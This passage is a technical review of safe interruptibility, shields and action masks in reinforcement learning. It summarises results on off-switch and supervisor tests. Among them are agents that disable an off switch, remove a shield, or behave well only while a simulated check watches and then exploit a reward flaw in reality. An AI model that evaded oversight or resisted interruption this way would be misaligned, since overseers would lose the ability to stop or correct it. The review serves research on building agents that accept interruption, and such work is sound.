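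Whether Q-learning meets this requirement depends on what the agents can see. Joint action learners observe what every agent did and keep a separate value for each combination of actions. They pass, because a combination has the same consequences whether the agents chose it or an operator forced part of it. Independent learners keep values only for their own actions and experience everyone else's behaviour as part of the environment. They fail even in a game with a single state. Two agents each pick 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if the picks match. Interruptions force the first agent to pick 0 and the second to pick 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and picks at random a fraction ε of the time. When the first agent picks 0, it earns the reward with probability

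(ε / 2) · (1 − θ)

If ε is 0.2, this falls from 10% without interruptions to 1% when θ is 0.9. Interrupting the second agent changes what the first agent learns about its own action.

Joint action learning is often impractical because the number of action combinations grows so quickly. Ten delivery robots with four actions each have more than a million. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose telling every agent when any of them was interrupted, and discarding those steps. They prove that this restores the property for independent learners, provided that interruptions do not depend on how the step turned out. If an operator discarded every step that ended in a particular state, the agents would learn that the state cannot be reached. The proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network may overfit the states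 into which interruptions push the agents.

### A model that covers shields and masks

In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, an interruption depends on the situation and not on what the agent was about to do. A shield usually lets the agent carry on unless it proposes something unsafe. The modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) of Langlois and Everitt includes this case. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states. A MAMDP adds an action selection function

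P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without a block, this is simply π(a | s). For a mask, it is π(a | s) divided by the total probability of the allowed actions if a is allowed, and 0 otherwise. Because the function takes the whole policy as an input, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the inside of a neural network, or who tests how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act. The same function can describe changes that nobody intended, such as a worn motor.

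Langlois and Everitt compare four learners. Three of them keep a table of values Q(s, a). After the agent has executed action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, they all apply the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · N − Q(s, a) ]

where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and N is the value that the algorithm assigns to the next state:

- For Q-learning, N is the largest value Q(s′, a′) among all actions a′.
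- For Virtual Sarsa, N is the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy in s′, as in Safe Sarsa.
- For Empirical Sarsa, N is the value of the action the agent actually executes in s′, after any block.

The fourth learner is an evolution strategy. It has no table and makes no use of individual steps. It tries out many variants of a policy, measures the total return of each, and moves towards the variants that earned most. Its objective is to find the policy π that maximises

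E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π ]

with all blocks in place.

Suppose the robot moves from the corridor to the landing, where its current estimates are 6 for forward, 4 for left and 3 for wait. Its policy is to go forward, but the shield makes it wait. Then N is 6 for Q-learning and for Virtual Sarsa (leaving aside random exploration), but 3 for Empirical Sarsa. The shield therefore lowers the value of going to the landing only under Empirical Sarsa.

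Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values that are optimal in the environment without any block. The equations these values must satisfy contain the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, but not P_A, so the solution can't depend on P_A. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result from interruptions that depend on the state to blocks that depend on the policy in any way. The evolution strategy instead optimizes return with the block in place, since P_A affects every return it measures.

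Empirical Sarsa takes account of blocks at later steps but chooses its current action as though nothing could change it. This combination can be inconsistent, and then the algorithm has nothing to converge to. In Langlois and Everitt's example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has three actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 2, action 2 gives −2, and action 3 gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. The block replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. An agent that plans to take action 1 next values action 3 at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it should switch to action 3. Once it always chooses action 3, the block applies, the value drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and it should switch back. Langlois and Everitt prove that Empirical Sarsa finds a consistent solution when one exists.

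### Two incentives to avoid a block

A learner that takes account of a block can reduce the loss in two ways. It can steer towards states with less blocking, as with the delivery robot in the dim corridor, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its policy to pass the check, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. The robot might propose a slightly slower approach that the shield happens to classify as safe, or behave well in a test that decides whether it may go near the stairs.

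Langlois and Everitt derive these incentives from causal diagrams. The learner has an incentive to adapt its policy to a block only if it optimises a reward that depends on both the policy and the block. The kind of incentive depends on where their influences meet. If they meet at the executed action, shaping the policy can help. If they meet only at a later step, after the policy has influenced which state the agent is in, steering can help.

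| Learner | Incentive to steer towards less blocking | Incentive to shape the policy so that it passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | yes |

A "no" means that the block does not influence which policy the algorithm converges to. The agent can still get past the block by coincidence. For example, if the button that disables an interruption lies on the shortest path to the goal, a Q-learning agent will step on it too.

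### An agent that behaves well only in the test

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment, Simulation-Oversight, in which the learners should end up with different policies. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. The agent can also abort, for a reward of −3.

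Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation and forces the agent to abort if the policy exploits the flaw there. The supervisor never checks what the agent is about to do in reality.

Langlois and Everitt trained each learner 100 times, for 10 million steps per run, and all 100 runs of a given learner ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the last column follow from the rewards and the 10% rule.

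| Policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wants | reality | completes | completes | 1.8 |

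Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa behaved as if there were no supervisor, and the supervisor caught them nearly every time. They began with the policy the supervisor wants because of how the program broke ties, but abandoned it for one that earned far less reward. Empirical Sarsa avoided reality because it had learned that it would have to abort there. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data, but it found the most rewarding policy, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality.

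Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, although they earn the least reward, because their failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious. This is a good argument while someone is watching, but all four learners would exploit the flaw if the supervisor left, so none of them has learned the intended behaviour from being blocked.

The 100 identical runs show that the algorithms do what the theorems predict in an environment with three decisions, but they are not evidence about larger systems. The supervisor's check also leaves a gap that matters for the theory. In simulation, the Q-learning agent chose randomly among three actions, including exploiting the flaw, 10% of the time and otherwise exploited the flaw, so it did so with probability 0.933. In the remaining 6.7% of its visits to reality, the supervisor let it act freely, so it could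 discover that exploiting the flaw there gives a reward of 3.

### The off switch and the whisky

The other two tests come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents small grid environments for several safety problems. In Off-Switch, the agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 and loses 1 per step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by taking a detour over a button. Since the interruptions are there for safety, the agent should leave the button alone.

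In Whisky-Gold, the agent walks towards gold worth 50 and passes a bottle of whisky worth 5. If it drinks the whisky, 90% of its later actions are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold. This change to its actions is damage, so the agent should avoid it.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network learners on Off-Switch. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. They dropped the worst quarter of their 20 training runs because A2C was unstable. In Whisky-Gold, Rainbow drank the whisky, and a version with the Sarsa update avoided it. They argued that these results arose because off-policy algorithms learn the best policy as if they could follow it perfectly, whereas on-policy algorithms adapt to the flaws of the policy they actually follow.

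Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with their four learners, on a smaller grid for the whisky.

| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the interruptions, so the on-policy/off-policy distinction can't be the explanation. Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether the blocked or altered actions enter the objective it optimises. The result for Virtual Sarsa on Off-Switch is less clear than it appears in the table, because individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in this environment.

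An observation by Leike and colleagues fits the newer explanation. Rainbow normally computes its updates from the rewards of several consecutive steps. With three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so they reduced the number to one. A three-step update includes the rewards of the actions the agent executed after the first one, so the estimate reflects the effect of the whisky. An engineer who chooses an off-policy algorithm because interruptions don't affect what it learns can therefore lose that property by using multi-step updates, which may seem to affect only efficiency.

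No learner in the table behaves correctly in both environments, because each one either accounts for changed actions in both or ignores them in both. For example, a delivery robot whose algorithm ignores the shield will also ignore a failing wheel motor.

### Why the recorded action matters

All the results for Q-learning assume that the algorithm records the executed action. If it records the proposed action instead, the block becomes part of the environment. Suppose the block depends only on the state and the proposed action b. From the learner's point of view, the probability of reaching s′ after proposing b is then

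P′(s′ | s, b) = Σ over a of P(executing a | s, b) · P(s′ | s, a)

This describes an ordinary environment in which an action named "forward" sometimes makes the agent wait. Q-learning converges to the best policy for that environment, as it would for any other, and so adapts to the block.

The robot on the landing learns from this naive record that proposing forward wastes a step when the shield makes it wait, so it turns left to the lift instead. This is useful as long as the shield stays on. In Off-Switch, the agent learns from the same record that the interruption cell holds it whatever it proposes, which gives it a reason to press the button. Leike and colleagues therefore had to alter their implementation. During an interruption, the agent might propose left while the environment executes up, and Rainbow avoided the button only when it updated its estimate for up, the executed action.

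Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can use this to get the right behaviour in both environments. The program would record the executed action when a human interrupts the agent, and the proposed action when the whisky randomises it. The method requires knowing the source of each change. It also fails when the block depends on more than the current proposal. In Simulation-Oversight, what happens after the agent proposes to exploit in reality depends on what its policy would do in simulation, so no fixed set of transition probabilities can describe the outcome.

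Which action the learner records also explains how two seemingly conflicting theorems can both hold. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so their learner adapts to it and can reach the best return of any safe policy. In Orseau and Armstrong's proof, Q-learning records the executed action and reaches the policy that would be best without interruptions. If the two policies differ, one algorithm can't learn both in the same states, so a designer has to decide whether the policy should perform well with the filter in place or be unaffected by it. Benchmarks of continuous safety filters test which action is better to record in practice.

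### Blocks that never lift

The theorems about Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa also assume that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt note that random exploration doesn't ensure this in a MAMDP, because randomly chosen actions can be blocked too. A shield that always blocks an action violates the assumption.

Orseau and Armstrong meet it by letting some interruptions fail. One of their schedules is

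θ = 1 − c′ / log t

where t is the number of steps so far and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, about 7% of the interruptions still fail after a million steps, and about 5% after a billion. With c′ = 0.01, only 0.07% fail after a million steps, but the agent then learns correspondingly slowly about what it is not supposed to do. This may be acceptable for a warehouse robot in the rain. It isn't acceptable for a robot at the top of a stairwell, where each failed interruption is a fall.

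A small example shows what can go wrong without such exceptions. The discount factor is 0.9. In state A, the agent can stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or go to state B, which gives no reward. In B, it can wait, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. A shield permanently blocks the only other action in B, jumping, so the table still holds jumping's initial value of 10. Programmers often start with high values to encourage the agent to try every action.

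If Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions in B, it values going at 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is more than the 1 for stopping, so the agent goes to B, where the shield prevents it from jumping and it has to wait. It receives 0.5 one step later, discounted to 0.45, when it could have had 1. The error persists however often this happens, because in B the agent only updates the value of waiting.

With an initial value of 0, the agent would value going at 0.45 and stop in A, which is the best policy behind the shield. But if jumping would give a reward of 10, the best policy without the shield is to go, and the agent has no way to learn this. The theorem guarantees the best unblocked policy, but here the agent's choice depends on whether the programmer set the table's initial values above or below about 1.1. In a neural network, the estimate for an action the agent has never executed depends on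 what the network has learned about other actions and states, which is harder to predict than an initial value.

The usual remedy is to take the maximum over the allowed actions only. The agent then values going at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and correctly prefers to stop, whatever the initial value of jumping was. But the update now depends on which actions are allowed, so the agent can learn to remove the block. Suppose that jumping pays 10 and that the agent has a third action in A that removes the shield and takes one step. Removing the shield, going to B and jumping is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so the agent will remove the shield. If the agent's estimate for jumping were correct and it took the maximum over all actions, it would value going at 9 and leave the shield in place.

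When an action is permanently blocked, tabular Q-learning therefore either relies on a value it has never tested or has an incentive to steer around the block. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue the episode in a simulation after an interruption, which could supply the missing experience if the simulation models the dangerous action accurately.

### Policy-gradient methods

Many modern agents use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, instead of the update rules in these theorems. As *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains, these methods raise the probability of actions that led to high returns and lower the probability of actions that led to low ones. The oldest, REINFORCE, uses each batch of experience once, while PPO uses it several times. Because the policy changes between these updates, PPO applies a correction based on the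 probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data.

Both calculations assume that the agent drew the recorded action from its policy. If a shield replaces the proposed action and the program records the executed one, this assumption fails. PPO's ratio doesn't correct for this because it compares two versions of the policy and leaves out the shield. If the program records the proposed action, and the shield reacts only to the state and the proposal, the assumption holds. The method then improves the return with the shield in place, which should create the same two incentives as in the evolution strategy. With a mask, the program can avoid the mismatch by using the masked probabilities in its calculations.

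There is little theory for the mismatched case. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt ran one experiment with REINFORCE, in an environment with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0 and −1. A modification makes the agent execute an action less often the more probable it is under the policy. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the action with reward 1 but received an average reward of −0.46, because the modification usually made them execute a different action. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the action with reward −1 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its probability almost equally between the actions with rewards 1 and 0, and averaged −0.54. It neither ignored the modification nor exploited it, and Langlois and Everitt leave an exact account of its behaviour to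 future work. Together with A2C's use of the button in Off-Switch, this result is a reason not to assume that the guarantees for Q-learning also hold for PPO.

### Building the response into the reward or the goal

Besides choosing the algorithm, a designer can influence how an agent responds to blocks by penalizing them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) considers an agent that trains in a modified environment where an intervention ends the episode with a penalty. It proves that if the agent always has some action that does not trigger an intervention, every optimal policy in this environment avoids interventions entirely. This is the reverse of safe interruptibility, since the agent is supposed to learn from the interventions. Like any penalty for blocked proposals, this penalty also rewards an agent for evading the sensor.

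*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes the opposite approach and changes the goal so that the agent gains nothing by resisting. The paper gives a procedure for turning any goal from a basic class into one under which the agent is interruptible and accepts later changes to its goal, and proves that this does not reduce performance under a stated condition. Because the property belongs to the new goal, it should also hold for agents that maximise their return, which have both incentives under an ordinary goal. The new goal gives the agent no reason to refrain from preventing an update if doing so carries no penalty, so the paper recommends attaching at least a small penalty to interference.

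### Blocks that affect an agent's memory

The theorems about single agents with value tables assume that the agent sees the full state at every step. Many practical agents do not, and rely on a memory of earlier observations instead. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the MAMDP to this case and studies a simulated drone that must avoid other aircraft using incomplete traffic data. A pilot or a collision-avoidance system sometimes takes over the steering temporarily.

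During the override, the drone's network keeps updating its memory, but with observations from manoeuvres that its policy did not choose. Conrad and colleagues found that task information was harder to read out of the memory after an override, and that the risk of collision rose once the policy was back in control. The disturbed memory changes the drone's actions, which change its flight path and so its next observations, so the disturbance can outlast the override. They also designed networks that receive information about the override. The best one reduced collisions after overrides by 74% compared with the standard network, without doing worse in flights without overrides.

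This problem can occur without further learning or any incentive to resist. Even if every override is correct and the policy has learned nothing about overrides, the drone may still fly worse for some time after it regains control. The proofs of Orseau and Armstrong and of Langlois and Everitt do not address this problem because they concern the policy that training finally produces.

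## Experiments that train with an action mask and then remove it

Agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO often use action masks during training. A masked policy never takes a forbidden action, so its behaviour looks the same whether it has learned to avoid the action or the mask merely prevents it. Removing the mask after training shows which has happened.

### What a mask does to the gradient

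Huang and Ontañón explain the mechanism with an agent that makes a single choice among four actions, always receives a reward of 1, and then stops. Its network gives each action i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, and the probability of the action is

π(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

All four logits start at 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. When the agent takes action 1 and earns the reward, the policy gradient raises the logit of action 1 in proportion to 1 − π(1) and lowers the logit of every other action in proportion to that action's probability. If action 3 is invalid, the mask replaces its logit with a large negative number.

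| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The gradient for action 3 is zero because the mask replaced the network's score for that action with a constant, so the probabilities no longer depend on the score. Huang and Ontañón prove that the last row is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable, which is all the standard policy gradient theorem requires. Masked training therefore improves the masked policy, but it teaches the network nothing directly about the forbidden action.

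Suppose training ends with logits of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the mask has been hiding one of the actions with a logit of 1. Behind the mask, the agent takes its favourite action 79% of the time. If someone lifts the mask, the forbidden action has a probability of

e¹ / (e³ + 3e¹) ≈ 0.096

or 9.6% per step. Over 20 such steps, the agent takes it at least once with probability 1 − 0.904²⁰, or about 87%. To reduce this to 1%, the logit would have to fall from 1 to about −4.4, and masked training gives it no push in that direction. An agent that always takes the action with the highest logit would avoid the forbidden one in this example, but only because its logit happened to end up below 3.

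In a real network, the hidden logit can also drift, because all states share most of the network's parameters. If the delivery robot learns to drive forward along corridors, the parameter changes may also raise the logit for driving forward on the landing, where the mask hides the increase.

### Whether a masked agent seeks out weaker masks

If the masked gradient is the true gradient of the return with the mask in place, training favours whatever earns the most under the mask. When the forbidden actions are rewarding, that includes going to states where the mask forbids less, which is the steering incentive that Langlois and Everitt describe. This is an inference from the proof, and none of the experiments below tests it.

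Suppose the delivery robot can go over the edge in seven steps through the dim side corridor, where the mask fails to trigger. The return is 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.8, compared with about 3.5 for the lift. Once the robot finds this route by chance, the policy gradient will make the robot more likely to take it again.

A second pull may come from entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for choosing unpredictably so that it keeps exploring. Entropy is highest when all permitted actions are equally likely, and then equals the natural logarithm of their number, or about 0.7 for two actions and 2.3 for ten. Algorithms such as SAC count future entropy as part of the return, which can favour states with more permitted actions even if those actions bring no reward. PPO usually applies the bonus only to the current choice, which doesn't create this preference. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025)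 reports that, in experiments with penalised constraints, entropy regularisation biased learning towards keeping many viable actions available, which made the policies more robust to noise in their actions. Whether masks produce the same effect is an open question.

### Harvesting without the mask

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón tested mask removal on agents trained with PPO to play a small real-time strategy game on square maps of four sizes. In games of at most 200 steps, the agent earns 1 point each time a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker delivers it to the base. An order has eight components, including the type of action and the direction, but the mask covered only the unit receiving the order and the unit to attack. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four random seeds.

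They compared four strategies:

- the mask is present in training and evaluation;
- the mask is present in training but absent in evaluation;
- there is no mask, and each invalid order costs a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1;
- the mask determines which action the agent takes, but the update uses the unmasked probabilities, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking.

| Average return | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
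|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask kept | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| No mask, best of the four penalties | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Naive masking | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |

Without the mask, the agents lost about a sixth of their return on the smallest map and more than half on the two largest. On the 24 × 24 map, they also wasted an average of 150 orders per episode on cells with no valid unit. That is still far better than choosing cells at random, and an agent trained with neither mask nor penalty sent 198 orders per episode to such cells. The network had evidently learned a good deal about which units to use, just because masked training raised the scores of the useful ones.

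The worse results on large maps are plausibly due to the number of masked actions, which can have a high total probability even when each one is unlikely. Suppose the right unit has a logit of 5 and all masked cells still have logits of 0. With 14 masked cells, as on the 4 × 4 map, the agent picks the right unit with probability 148 / (148 + 14), or 91%. With 574 masked cells, as on the 24 × 24 map, the probability is only 148 / (148 + 574), or about 21%.

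Penalising invalid orders can teach an agent to avoid them without a mask, but only if the agent still explores enough to learn the task. On the 4 × 4 map, the agent with a penalty of 0.01 earned the full return of 40 and gave almost no invalid orders, so it did better without a mask than the agent whose mask was removed after training. On the larger maps, most penalised agents also stopped giving invalid orders, but they hardly ever harvested anything. On the 10 × 10 map, agents with the 0.01 penalty took 1.57% of training to find their first reward, compared with 0.05% for agents with a mask. A penalty of 1 discouraged exploration so much that the agents earned nothing even on the smallest map.

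Naive masking looks best in the table, and on the smallest map the agents learned to cross to the far side for extra resources. However, the policy changed far more between updates than under any other strategy, and on the 24 × 24 map the agents took 49% of training to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for proper masking. Naive masking creates a mismatch because the update does not account for how blocking actions changed the agent's choices.

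In the four-action example, the naive update would lower the invalid action's logit by 0.25, making the agent less likely to choose that action once the mask is removed. But the logit falls only because every reward in the example is positive. PPO compares each result with an average, and a worse-than-average result raises the logits of all the actions not taken, including the invalid one. If the average is accurate, these increases and decreases cancel out. Huang and Ontañón did not test naive masking with the mask removed.

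### Why training without a mask suppresses useful actions

Training without any mask wastes turns. It can also suppress an action in unvisited states where that action is valid, as *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* shows. For example, an agent that has to walk down a corridor and then choose "descend" at a staircase may have unlearned "descend" by the time it arrives.

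Zabounidis and colleagues, who wrote the paper, prove a bound on this effect. Let φ(s) be the activations of the network's last hidden layer in state s, and let each action's logit be a weighted sum of them. Let s* be an unvisited state where action a is valid. The theorem has two main conditions:

1. In every visited state, a is invalid and worse than the best valid action by some margin.
2. The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0. Here c(s) is the probability of a in state s, multiplied by how much worse a is than the policy's average.

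Each update then lowers the logit of a at s* by the learning rate times the left-hand side of the second condition. If K is the sum of these reductions and all n actions started out equally likely, the probability of a when the agent first arrives at s* satisfies

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

The proof relies on the changes to all the logits in a state adding up to zero. Lowering one logit raises the others on average, so the sum in the denominator of the probability cannot shrink to offset this. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 2.3%, and lowering the logit by a total of K = 5 reduces it to at most 0.016%.

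The decay is exponential in K, but K may not grow steadily. The factor c(s) contains the probability of a in the visited states, which falls during training, so later updates tend to add less to K. The theorem also treats the features as fixed, whereas a real network learns them during training.

The experiments used PPO in three environments, including Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. The agent can descend to the next floor only from a ladder, after killing at least eight monsters. Without a mask, the probability of descending when it was possible fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed at roughly 50% or higher. Suppression mainly delayed learning, since the unmasked agents eventually recovered. After a billion frames, the best of them scored 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked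 agents.

Entropy regularisation is a possible remedy because it discourages very small probabilities. The March 2026 version of the paper proves that it sets a lower bound on the probability, but the bound can be useless in practice. With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is e^(−10,000). In the version for an August 2026 conference, Zabounidis and colleagues call the remedy "reactive rather than preventive", because it acts directly only once the agent has visited the state.

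### Two conflicting results on removing the mask

A mask prevents suppression, but it also removes the training signal that would teach the network where an action is valid. To measure this, Zabounidis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the network's features in states where an action is valid and in states where it is not. In masked agents the correlation stayed at about 0.8 or higher, so the network barely distinguished the two. In unmasked agents it fell to about 0.3 for "descend". The masked policy also gave "descend" a probability of roughly 30% to 50% in states where it was invalid. If all 43 actions had equal scores, each would have a probability of 2.3%, so the score for "descend" had clearly risen in those states too. It rose because the action was useful in states where the mask allowed it.

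These agents seemed to collapse when they lost the mask. Their return fell to −0.9 in Craftax with all three types of network, and from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3 in a simple corridor game. This looks much worse than the 2020 result, where agents kept between 43% and 84% of their return without the mask.

But the two experiments removed the mask in different ways. Huang and Ontañón let the policy choose among all actions. Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the true mask with a classifier's prediction of which actions were valid. According to their appendix, the agents trained only with a mask collapsed because they had no such classifier. The paper does not explain what supplied the predictions instead. If it was an untrained or arbitrary output, it may have blocked the actions the policy would otherwise have chosen, which is a much harsher test than having no mask.

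The score supports this reading. Craftax subtracts 0.1 for each lost point of health, so an agent that loses nine points and achieves nothing scores −0.9. Invalid actions only waste a turn, and a policy that wasted half or even three quarters of its turns should still achieve something with the rest. This score is therefore weak evidence about how a policy trained with a mask behaves when it can choose any action. The correlations and the high probability of "descend" are better evidence. They show that the policy relied on the mask, but not that the policy was useless without it.

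The experiments also differ in other ways, such as the games and the share of the action that the mask covered. Running the Craftax agents without any mask would be a simple way to settle the question.

### Teaching the agent to predict the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues also propose a way to prepare an agent for losing its mask, which they call feasibility classification. During training, the network gets an additional output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid, and the true mask provides the correct answers. The training objective becomes

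L = L_PPO + λ · L_classification

with λ = 10. Because the classifier and the policy share their hidden layers, the network has to develop features that distinguish valid from invalid states. At deployment, the predictions take the place of the mask, and the agent can choose only actions that the classifier considers valid with a probability above 0.5.

The experiments compared two ways of weighting the classifier's errors. Focal loss gives more weight to examples that are hard to classify. The KL-balanced loss also accounts for how much a wrong prediction would change the policy, so an error about an action the agent would never choose counts for little. The table gives average returns in Craftax for a simple network, a network with recurrent memory, and a hybrid that combines a transformer with other sequence layers.

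| Training | Mask at evaluation | Simple | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | none | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | true | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Mask only | predicted | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Mask and focal loss | true | 24.6 | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| Mask and focal loss | predicted | 13.7 | 27.5 | 21.2 |
| Mask and KL-balanced loss | true | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
| Mask and KL-balanced loss | predicted | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

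With the KL-balanced loss, the hybrid agent scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions instead of the true mask. This was about 11% below its score with the true mask and about the same as the score of an agent trained without a mask. Zabounidis and colleagues also claim that the classifier improves performance when the true mask is available, but in Craftax it did so only for the hybrid network. The other two networks did slightly worse with the classifier.

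Masked training was not necessary for a good classifier. In another experiment, an agent that learned the classifier while training without a mask performed just as well with predicted masks, although it learned the game more slowly at first.

In terms of the four tests, the classifier results don't quite show that the agent behaves acceptably after the block is lifted, because the classifier is a copy of the block and Zabounidis and colleagues did not report how well the policy does without it. The classifier was right about 99% of the time, which is enough when a mistake wastes a turn. But if a robot's classifier wrongly permitted a dangerous action in 1% of the situations where the policy would otherwise take it, the robot would have a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 100 such situations. The error rate for dangerous actions could also be higher than the average, because most predictions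 concern actions that are easy to classify.

### Shields for lava and pursuers

Pranger and Könighofer tested masks against harmful actions in their 2026 experiments. They added hazards to MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, and used shields that mask every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that accepts masks, and averaged five runs for each setting.

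In the first environment, the agent must cross slippery tiles beside lava to reach a goal. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 in the lava, and has a 10% chance of slipping in a fixed direction on each slippery tile. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents soon earned high rewards and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell in throughout training. In the second environment, an adversary patrols the grid, and the shield permits no risk of being caught. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal quickly, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably.

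These are good results for the first two tests, since the shields prevented most accidents without spoiling the task. Pranger and Könighofer did not remove the shields after training, so the experiments don't show whether the agents had learned to avoid the lava themselves. The shielded agent may not have, because it had little experience of lava and received no direct gradient for the masked moves, whereas the unshielded agent had been punished many times for falling in. But the shielded agent had also learned a route away from the lava, and might stay on it.

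A shield that is too strict can leave the agent with little to learn. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests two shields for groups of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. One restricted movement so severely that, with it in place, trained policies did only slightly better than random ones. The more permissive shield balanced safety and performance better.

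### Masking a motive instead of an action

An agent trained with a policy gradient learns nothing directly about an action it never takes. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, avoid this problem by letting the agent take the unwanted action during training and masking the reward for it. They used Coup, a card game in which players may claim to hold cards they don't have. An opponent can challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card.

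The agent keeps four value estimates for each action: how much it contributes to winning, to successful lies, to successful challenges and to tricking opponents into mistaken challenges. It multiplies each estimate by a weight from a list called the strategy mask, then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a bluff is valued at 4 for winning and 1 for lying, and an honest move at 3.5 and 0.

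| Weight on lying | Bluff | Honest move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 | bluff |
| 0 | 4 | 3.5 | bluff |
| −1 | 3 | 3.5 | honest move |

Keane and colleagues trained an agent with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on everything else. It lied when that helped it win, and it learned to predict the rewards for lying although it ignored them. They then changed the weight on lying without further training and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1 on lying, up to 70% of its actions were lies, and it won less often. With negative weights, lying fell almost to zero and the agent won nearly as often as before. The same pattern appeared against each version's hardest opponents.

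The method can suppress a behaviour after training because the agent has learned what the behaviour is worth. But this works only if the agent can tell some lies during training without doing harm, so it would not help with the stairwell. A negative weight also penalises lying without blocking it, so the agent would still bluff if the expected gain outweighed the penalty. Since the lying reward counts only successful lies, the penalty falls on bluffs that the agent expects to succeed.

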